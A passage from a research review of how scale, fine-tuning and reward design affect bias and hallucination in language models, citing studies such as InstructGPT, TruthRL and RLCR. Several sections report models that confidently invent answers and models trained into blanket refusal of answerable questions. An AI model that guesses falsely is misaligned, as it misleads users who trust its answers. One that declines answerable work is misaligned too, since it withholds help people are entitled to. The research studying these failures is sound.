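Accuracy rose with size in every model family. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 49% at 0.6 billion parameters to 89% at 8 billion. Bias showed no simple trend with size. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, so the results don't cover models the size of leading chatbots.

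A quantized model can appear fairer because it abstains more often. Paxton and colleagues made five quantized versions of each model, 50 in total. Of these, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original model, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer.

The clearest case was a 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2. After quantization, its share of biased answers fell by 15 percentage points, while its share of mistaken "unknown" answers rose by 16 points. Its accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%. In one question, an African truck driver pays with a food-assistance card and a Hispanic driver pays with a Black Amex. Asked who has an exclusive credit card, the original model chose the African driver, which counts as a biased answer. The quantized model replied "Can't be determined", which is also wrong but doesn't count as biased.

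Paxton and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered with "unknown" and removed that option. In Qwen3 and Gemma-3, larger models more often gave counter-stereotyped answers to negative questions and stereotyped answers to positive ones. Under BBQ's definitions, both mean choosing the boy in the maths example, whether the question is who is bad at maths or who is good at it. The forced choice reveals preferences that "unknown" had hidden, but here the larger models show a stronger preference for naming one group, which is different from a stronger belief in the stereotype.

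The wording of the prompt also mattered greatly. Paxton and colleagues used five wordings of the same task, and only 14 of the 50 quantized versions changed their share of biased answers in the same direction under all five. A study that uses one wording could easily report a trend that another wording would reverse.

### Models that take in images

*AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that larger models are less biased among those that process both images and text. The researchers told models the viewer's gender, age or education, then asked them to judge the quality and appeal of photographs and the emotion each one evokes. They measured bias as how much the answers changed with the stated identity. In a hypothetical example, if a model predicted fear for 8% of photographs with female viewers and 4% with male viewers, each group would differ from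 the average by 2 percentage points.

In the InternVL2.5 family, this measure of bias fell steadily across six model sizes, from 1 billion to 38 billion parameters, and smaller models in other families also tended to be more biased. Li and colleagues caution that larger models are often trained on broader data, which may explain part of the trend. The ideal score may also not be zero, since real groups of viewers can differ in taste.

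A year later, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, found no general trend. They turned ambiguous written scenarios from BBQ into 126,400 generated pictures of two people and tested 23 models on them. For example, a model is shown a thin person and a fat person who are running for mayor and is asked which would make a worse mayor. The fairness score, shown here for two model families, is the share of "unknown" answers.

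| Model | Parameters | "Unknown", text only | "Unknown", picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 47% | 13% |
| | 7 billion | 91% | 66% |
| | 32 billion | 94% | 81% |
| | 72 billion | 95% | 85% |
| InternVL3.5 | 1 billion | 71% | 26% |
| | 2 billion | 60% | 17% |
| | 4 billion | 81% | 38% |
| | 8 billion | 85% | 57% |
| | 14 billion | 88% | 43% |
| | 30 billion (mixture of experts) | 92% | 79% |
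| | 38 billion | 91% | 38% |

On the text version, larger models in both the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 families abstained more often, apart from two dips. With pictures, Qwen2.5-VL still improved with size, but InternVL3.5 showed no clear trend. Its 30-billion-parameter model did best, and its largest, with 38 billion, did worse than its 8-billion model. Unlike the rest of the family, the 30-billion model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A developer who tested only the text version would have expected the 38-billion InternVL model to be among the fairest.

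Misreading the pictures does not explain the failures. Rezaei and colleagues separately asked seven models which person in the picture had the relevant attribute, and the models were right at least 90% of the time. When models did name a person in the main test, they chose the stereotyped answer about 77% of the time across all settings. The benchmark has no clear scenarios, so a model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score.

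### Comparing people or judging them one at a time

Li and colleagues described one viewer at a time, whereas Rezaei and colleagues put two people side by side. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters by rewriting existing bias tests in both forms. In their example, a school is hiring a maths teacher. In the comparative form, the model chooses whether the school should hire Mary or James. In the isolated form, it answers yes or no about each candidate in a separate prompt. They sampled 25 answers to every prompt and, in the comparative form, also reversed the order of the options.

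The gap between a model's preferences for two groups is 0 if it treats them equally and 1 or −1 if it always prefers the same one. In decisions that benefit the person chosen, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of about zero when it judged men and women separately. When it had to choose between a man and a woman, the gap was 0.77, which means it chose the woman about 88% of the time.

A weak preference could produce such a large gap. If a model would accept both candidates, asking a yes-or-no question about each hides any preference between them, but a forced choice lets even a slight preference decide every case. The forced choice therefore measures how consistent a preference is more than how strong it is, though a candidate rejected because of a weak preference still loses the job.

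Marcuzzi and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the size of the gap and the number of parameters across 12 models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six families. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap increases with the number of parameters along a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relationship. The table gives their results for gender, with statistically significant values in bold.

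| What the model judges | Test | Compared | Judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is odder | StereoSet | **0.69** | **0.68** |
| Which sentence is odder | RedditBias | **0.71** | 0.46 |
| Who did something in an ambiguous story | BBQ | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Who should get a benefit | DiscrimEvalGen | **0.82** | 0.02 |
| Who wrote a toxic sentence | DecodingTrust-Toxicity | 0.33 | −0.35 |

Across gender, race and religion, nine of the 15 correlations were significant in the comparative form and only one in the isolated form. A larger gap does not always mean more prejudice against the disadvantaged group. Models favoured women in DiscrimEvalGen, and in the toxicity test they overwhelmingly attributed the sentences to men. In Gao and colleagues' hiring study, most models favoured Black-sounding names or showed no racial gap.

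Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more stereotypes and are better at reasoning their way to a choice. Their experiments support a role for reasoning. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to answer immediately, its gap in the benefit decisions fell from 0.77 to 0.24. Even when models claimed to be choosing at random, most still tended to pick the same group after the researchers swapped the options.

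The evidence for the correlation with size is weaker than the evidence for the effect of comparison itself. The correlation is based on only twelve models, and the two largest, with 70 billion parameters each, are both built on Llama, so one family could account for much of the trend. When the researchers included all 19 of their models, only five of the 15 comparative correlations with total parameters were significant, against four of the isolated ones, one of which was negative. Size is also an awkward measure for the added models, because several of them are mixtures of experts.

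With those reservations, the distinction helps to sort the earlier results.

| Study | Both groups in one prompt? | Option to decline? | Bias in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, choosing names | Yes | No | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues, rating a statement | Yes, but as one statement | Yes | Lower |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | No | No | Slightly higher |
| Paxton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No simple trend |
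| Li and colleagues | No | No | Lower |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Depends on the family |

As models grew, bias rose most clearly in tests where the model had to choose between groups and could not decline, and fell in tests where it judged one statement or one viewer. In the two studies that compared groups but allowed "unknown" as an answer, the result depended on how each model family learned to abstain. The results from Elbouanani and colleagues do not fit this pattern, perhaps because their score rewards consistency.

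Letting a model decline to answer does not remove its underlying preference. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" to the comparative form of BBQ, ten models chose it for 80% to almost 100% of the gender questions. How often a model chose it did not predict how evenly it treated the groups in its remaining answers. Bias was smaller when the text contained the answer. The difference between the comparative and isolated forms then almost disappeared, and on BBQ the preference for stereotyped answers never exceeded 0.05.

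### Is there a scaling law for bias?

The Stanford report raised the possibility that bias could be predicted with a scaling law, as general performance already is. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), doubling a model's size might multiply its loss (the average training penalty) by 2^−α, where α is a positive number estimated from experiments. If α were 0.1, each doubling would cut the loss by about 7%, and ten doublings would halve it.

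*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) fitted curves relating loss to training computation on three social science tasks, using a controlled series of models trained on the same dataset with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. Loss fell steadily on all three tasks as computation grew, but the models were too weak to establish reliably how lower loss translates into more accurate answers.

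No comparable scaling law exists for social bias. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), a test of image-and-text models in educational settings, reports different trends for two model families under the heading "Scaling Laws of Model Bias". Bias fell steadily with size in LLaVA, but in Qwen3-VL it rose up to 8 billion parameters and was lower at 32 billion. The correlations that Marcuzzi and colleagues found are not a scaling law either, because they come from models trained on different data and do not predict the bias of a larger model.

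More data points alone would not solve the problem, because researchers first have to agree on what the curve should predict. Llama's largest base model scored 0.03 on the explicit test, the closest any result comes to bias disappearing with size, but 0.72 on the implicit test. Fitting the curve to explicit rather than implicit scores would therefore change the forecast for larger models from unsafe to safe.

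## Experiments on fine-tuning and human feedback against factual errors

Developers can control how much a model guesses more directly through training after pretraining than through model size, because they choose which answers to reward. Experiments since 2022 show that this training can greatly reduce false statements, but that some common forms of it increase them.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, using good answers that the contractors had written. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the researchers ran reinforcement learning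 against the reward model on 31,000 prompts. They mixed ordinary pretraining text into this last step because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at some reading and translation tests.

The clearest gain was on tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input. Invented information appeared in 41% of GPT-3's outputs on these tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, shows in more detail what each step changed.

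| Model (175 billion parameters) | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| InstructGPT, after all three steps | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced falsehoods mostly by making the models give uninformative answers. The large rise in useful answers came with reinforcement learning, though the automatic judges that scored the answers may exaggerate the gain. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement in human ratings as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

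InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises. They had told contractors to reward humility, which may explain why the model would not predict what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball is fired at it.

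The results for social bias were much worse. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them. If one sentence gets a share p, the entropy in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 79/21 split about 0.74, and complete certainty 0. The table shows average entropy on two sets of sentence pairs, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, with and without an instruction to be respectful and unbiased.

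| Model (175 billion parameters) | Winogender | Winogender, told to be respectful | CrowS-Pairs | CrowS-Pairs, told to be respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.410 | 0.362 |
| InstructGPT | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.413 | 0.243 |

Without the instruction, InstructGPT and GPT-3 have nearly the same bias scores. With it, InstructGPT looks more biased. But the score is based on entropy, which measures only certainty, so a model that always confidently chose the counter-stereotyped sentence would get the same low score. The training that halved invented content produced no clear improvement in bias. One plausible reason is that a contractor comparing two good answers rarely has reason to mark one down for calling a mechanic "he", so the reward model isn't trained to penalize it.

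### How fine-tuning can teach a model to invent facts

People or other models write fine-tuning examples, so the examples often contain facts that the base model never learned. Several researchers had suspected that training on such examples teaches a model to state things it does not know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions about people, places and organizations.

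The researchers first had to find out what the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions by how many of each question's 170 answers were right.

| Category | When the base model was right | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
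| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. They tested it on other questions, which it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining. Because the model always gave an answer, any fall in accuracy meant more false statements.

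The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned more unknown facts. A simple equation described the relationship well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the whole dataset. If half of the examples are unknown, learning them all should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with this mixture fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

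When the dataset contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell much further, from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On highly known questions, which the base model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm also spread across subjects. For example, training on unfamiliar locations could cause errors about who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping training at the peak and deleting the unknown examples each avoided most of the harm. The third remedy kept the unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". The next table gives their results for the half-and-half dataset, converted to shares of all test questions.

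| Answers given to unknown training questions | Training length | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped at the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped at the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, the new labels prevented about five wrong answers for every correct answer lost. The labels suit only the model they were made for, since another base model would have learned different facts. A model fine-tuned on "maybe known" examples reached 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for one fine-tuned only on "highly known" examples, the most familiar facts. The "maybe known" examples seem to train the model to retrieve facts it recalls less reliably.

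The study used one model and short answers, but later work has confirmed the main effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts held back from training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect and cites studies that found it in long answers and in individual claims within instruction data.

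Researchers explain the effect in two ways. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to guess when it doesn't know the answer. That fits a finding by Kang and colleagues, summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The 2026 replication instead describes the effect as forgetting, in which new facts disrupt old ones. Forgetting probably plays a large part, because guessing alone would not explain why the model lost so many highly known facts. Relabelling fits both explanations, since it discourages guessing and keeps the model from learning new facts.

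Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts to a model, but it is better for helping the model use facts it already has. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied this lesson to Llama 3 by choosing fine-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Confidence before and after human feedback

A model can decline the questions it is likely to get wrong only if its confidence reflects its chance of being correct. This calibration is different from accuracy, as three hypothetical models illustrate. Each answers 200 questions and gets 140 right.

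| Model | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 50 | 0 points |
| | 90% | 100 | 90 | 0 points |
| B | 90% | 200 | 140 | 20 points |
| C | 70% | 200 | 140 | 0 points |

Model B is overconfident. Models A and C are calibrated, but only A's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. A useful model therefore needs confidence that is accurate on average and also differs between easy and hard questions.

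GPT-4 became less well calibrated during RLHF but did not lose knowledge. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores on some exams changed much more, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry exam and falling from 90.9% to 84.1% on the SAT writing section.

The formula for the optimum of RLHF shows how confidence can rise without new knowledge. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the first is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher and β is 1, the odds grow from 1.5 to about 4.1, and the first answer's probability rises to 80%. This increase reflects raters' preferences, and the first answer is still right only 60% of the time.

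*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning also harms calibration, because the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and so does not penalize a lucky guess.

### Reasoning models and PersonQA

OpenAI trains its o-series models with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) published results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The last column below assumes that both published rates are shares of all questions, which is consistent with their sums.

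| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave both more correct answers and more false ones than its predecessor o1. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and said that it needed more research to find the cause. The table fits this explanation, since the share of questions with neither a correct nor a false answer fell by 29 points. Correct answers rose by 12 points and false ones by 17, so only about two in five of the additional answers were correct. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results partly to its smaller size.

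These figures do not prove that reinforcement learning caused the rise, because o1 also learned to reason through reinforcement learning and OpenAI did not publish the other differences between the models. Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that one internal test justified so many headlines.

Hallucination rates have not risen steadily in later models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, hallucinated on 49.1% of PersonQA and 78.2% of SimpleQA questions, according to lifearchitect (2025), in *The Memo*. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, so training a model to reason evidently does not force it to guess.

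By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the AA-Omniscience benchmark with an index of 44 in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. The improvement was largest when the models reasoned very little. This test may favour the newer model, because its predecessors had already failed in these conversations. OpenAI also warns that the error rates on these hard cases do not represent ordinary use.

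### The loss of refusals

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what reasoning training does by itself. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They gave the models unanswerable questions before and after training, told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, and compared their refusals.

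Refusals fell in every model on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been fine-tuned by its developers to follow instructions. On one set of mathematical word problems, it refused 30% of the unanswerable questions before further training for another purpose and 8% afterwards. If a fault counts as removed only when it does not return after further training, the earlier fine-tuning had not removed the tendency to invent answers.

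In one problem, consecutive positive integers are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original version, the numbers start at 1, which determines the answer, but the researchers deleted that condition. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That fits, but so does a set of 35 numbers starting at 18 with 21 erased, so the problem no longer has a single answer.

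As a remedy, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unanswerable. These problems made up 10% of the training data, and the model being trained earned a reward on them only for answering "I don't know". The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Refused unanswerable maths | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 23 |
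|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The remedy worked well for the three larger models, while the smallest needed a mixture with at least 30% unanswerable problems. It lowered scores slightly on MATH-500, a general test, and by up to 10 points on AMC 23, a set of only 40 competition problems.

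The reward rule may explain some of this loss in accuracy. Suppose 10% of training problems are incomplete and a model cannot tell which ones. Refusing earns a reward 10% of the time, while attempting an answer earns one with probability 0.9p, where p is the model's chance of solving a complete problem. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever p is below about 11%, even though most such problems have answers. If half the training problems are incomplete, refusing earns more at any p below 1. In the experiment with that mixture, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. A manual check also found mistakes in the training data, where about 13% of o3-mini's rewritten problems did not meet the criteria.

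Shi and colleagues interpret the refusals on factual questions as evidence that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The refusals are weaker evidence than this interpretation suggests, because every question in the factual test was unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located. A model that replied "I don't know" to all of them would have scored 100%. The researchers measured accuracy only on mathematics, so their results do not show whether the models still answered factual questions they could get right.

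### Preference tuning on fact-checked answers

Human raters may not check facts, so some researchers have replaced them with automatic fact-checking. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes this approach for biographies and medical questions. For biographies, the researchers chose 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing, and had the model write ten short biographies of each. An automatic method then estimated how truthful each biography was. The ten biographies of a person form up to 45 pairs, and in each the one rated more truthful becomes the preferred answer.

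Training can then use direct preference optimization, which lowers

−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), w is the more truthful text and l the less truthful one, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and π is the probability under the model in training. The penalty falls when w gains more probability than l, relative to where each started.

Because the model wrote all the candidate texts, this training mainly strengthens true statements that it could already produce. *FLAME* (2024) found that using more accurate texts from elsewhere as the preferred answers can backfire. The researchers had a model write biographies with and without retrieved documents, and they preferred the ones written with documents because those were more accurate. The resulting model hallucinated more than one given only supervised fine-tuning. When they instead scored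 the model's own unaided texts by the share of claims that a reference supported, preference tuning made it more accurate.

This agrees with the results of Gekhman and colleagues. The retrieved documents supplied facts that the model did not have in its parameters. Training it to prefer biographies based on those documents taught it to make similar claims without them, which is how a more accurate training set can produce a less accurate model.

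Training on biographies also transfers poorly to other subjects. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) applied several preference-learning algorithms to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Nearly all of them improved the model's biographies but did poorly on the other tests, including open-ended requests for information, questions with false premises and short questions about particular entities. A developer who measured accuracy only on biographies would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

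### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Other researchers have changed the reward so that abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a binary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with a ternary reward, which differs only in giving 0 for an abstention. The ternary reward's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer corresponds to t = 0.5 in the earlier penalty rule, t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

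The researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that generates several answers to each question and compares them. Each answer's "advantage" is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The table below applies this to an invented group of eight answers, of which seven are wrong and one is "I don't know".

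| Reward for a wrong answer | Reward for "I don't know" | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

Under the binary scheme, the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. In groups that contain a correct answer, "I don't know" earns a below-average reward and becomes less likely. Training can therefore only reduce abstention, which quickly dropped to nearly zero in the experiments of *TruthRL*. The ternary scheme kept it at a meaningful level.

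The last two rows of the table have the same advantages, although one penalty is ten times the other, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. A milder penalty therefore doesn't make the model less likely to abstain on questions it never gets right. *KARL* (2026) found that this can lead to a collapse. Early in training, most groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and all of these groups push the model towards abstaining. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are identical and the advantages are all zero, so the group gives no training signal towards answering. The model can then keep declining questions that it might have learned to answer.

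Developers can also adjust the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing this reward gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate values reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

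*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a different method, which retrieves documents during training and withholds the reward if they contradict the answer. No document contradicts "I don't know", so a model could earn the full reward by always saying it. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. If the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1, training to the optimum divides the weight of each wrong answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

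| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, before | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Familiar question, after | 98.9% | under 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Unfamiliar question, before | 0.1% | 94.9% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar question, after | 2% | under 0.1% | 98% |

Once wrong answers are almost gone, how often the model gives the correct answer rather than "I don't know" depends on its original balance between the two. A real model will do less well on questions outside its training data, where it has to judge from similar questions whether it knows the answer.

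The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way. Before training, it made many errors and rarely abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people, places and works, and on 27.5% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It lost less than 15% of its correct answers, and it abstained mainly on questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. To measure its knowledge separately, the researchers require it to answer every question.

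The hallucination rate alone would not show that knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%, with only about 1 billion parameters. *TIAR* (2026), a later method for training models to abstain, therefore measures both accuracy and how well the model's abstentions match the questions it should decline.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can also give its best answer together with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). After reasoning, the model states an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

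c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 0.3 and 0.57 if it states 0.9. When q equals p, the average total reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p, so the model still benefits from finding the answer most likely to be correct.

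The Brier score also rewards a model for being more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In the earlier example, model A has an average penalty of 0.17. Model C, which is always 70% confident, has a penalty of 0.21, and the overconfident model B has a penalty of 0.25.

RLCR substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others. This is more encouraging evidence of transfer than the tests of biography training. RLCR also did better than separate classifiers that assign a confidence to each answer after ordinary training. It does not itself prevent false answers, but applications could use its confidence scores to decide which answers to show. A medical application could withhold any answer below 95% confidence, while a brainstorming tool could show answers at 40%. The ternary reward instead builds a single threshold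 into the model during training.

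## Experiments on fine-tuning and human feedback against bias

Training against false statements works best when someone can mark each answer right or wrong. Bias is harder to train against because it is a pattern over many answers, each of which may look reasonable. Developers also need to know where a bias comes from, because fixing the base model could help every application that inherits the bias from it, while a bias from fine-tuning data has to be fixed separately in each application.

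### Changing the model before fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", their name for the claim that fine-tuned models inherit social bias. They trace the claim partly to the Stanford report. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for two tasks: identifying a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and marking toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

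For the occupation task, they measured bias before fine-tuning by how readily RoBERTa completed sentences such as "___ is a surgeon" with "he" rather than "she". After fine-tuning, they calculated

share of "she" surgeons recognized / share of "he" surgeons recognized,

where "she" and "he" are the pronouns in the original biographies. If the ratio is below 1, an employer who uses the classifier to find surgeons will overlook more of the "she" group.

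Steed and colleagues then separately tried subtracting the directions linked to gender from the pretrained model's word representations, adding random noise to those representations, and skipping pretraining to start from random parameters. None of these changes made much difference to the occupation classifier's bias. After the gender correction, it still recognized surgeons referred to as "he" about 1.3 times as often as those referred to as "she". Without pretraining, its pattern of bias across 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary model's.

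The version without pretraining is the most informative. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that a gender correction can hide a bias that is still there, so the first alteration alone would prove little. A model that starts from random parameters has no earlier stereotypes to hide, so it must have learned its bias from the biographies. A statistical analysis also suggested that the bias came from the fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation corresponded to a 6.5% rise in the ratio. A reduction in RoBERTa's own association as large as the one the correction produced for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%.

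Pretraining mattered more in the toxicity task. Steed and colleagues deleted from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned certain identity groups. This removed the original pattern of bias in a classifier without pretraining. The pretrained classifier's new pattern, however, had a correlation of 0.93 with its old one, and the classifier marked the single word "gay" as toxic. The researchers suspect RoBERTa learned this from insults on the web. Deleting a subject from the fine-tuning data can therefore leave the model relying on what it learned in pretraining.

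These results complicate the Stanford report's claim that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects. When the fine-tuning data taught the task directly, that data shaped the bias far more than the base model did. But the occupation task had more than 400,000 biographies, whereas many current applications prompt a finished chatbot without training it further, which leaves what it has already learned in place.

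Bias reductions made before fine-tuning can also persist afterward. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with an added objective against bias, then on another task without it. Steed and colleagues cite this as evidence that such an intermediate step can reduce bias in later tasks. The method may explain the difference, since further training changes much more of a model than subtracting a few directions from its word representations does.

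### Do tests of a base model predict harm?

The Stanford report asked that tests of a foundation model predict what happens in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, looked for such a link in word embeddings. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks, for example, whether male words are closer than female words to words about careers. For a word w and two lists A and B, it starts from

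average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B,

and compares this difference between male and female words.

The researchers raised or lowered the bias in the embeddings, then built two applications on them. One identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a system that associates farmers with men may choose the nurse. The other detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

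No correlation between the association score and bias in the application held across all the tasks and languages. The pronoun task showed a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings but none with fastText embeddings. In Spanish hate speech detection, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed a positive correlation overall. Developers therefore cannot assume that lowering the association score makes an application fairer.

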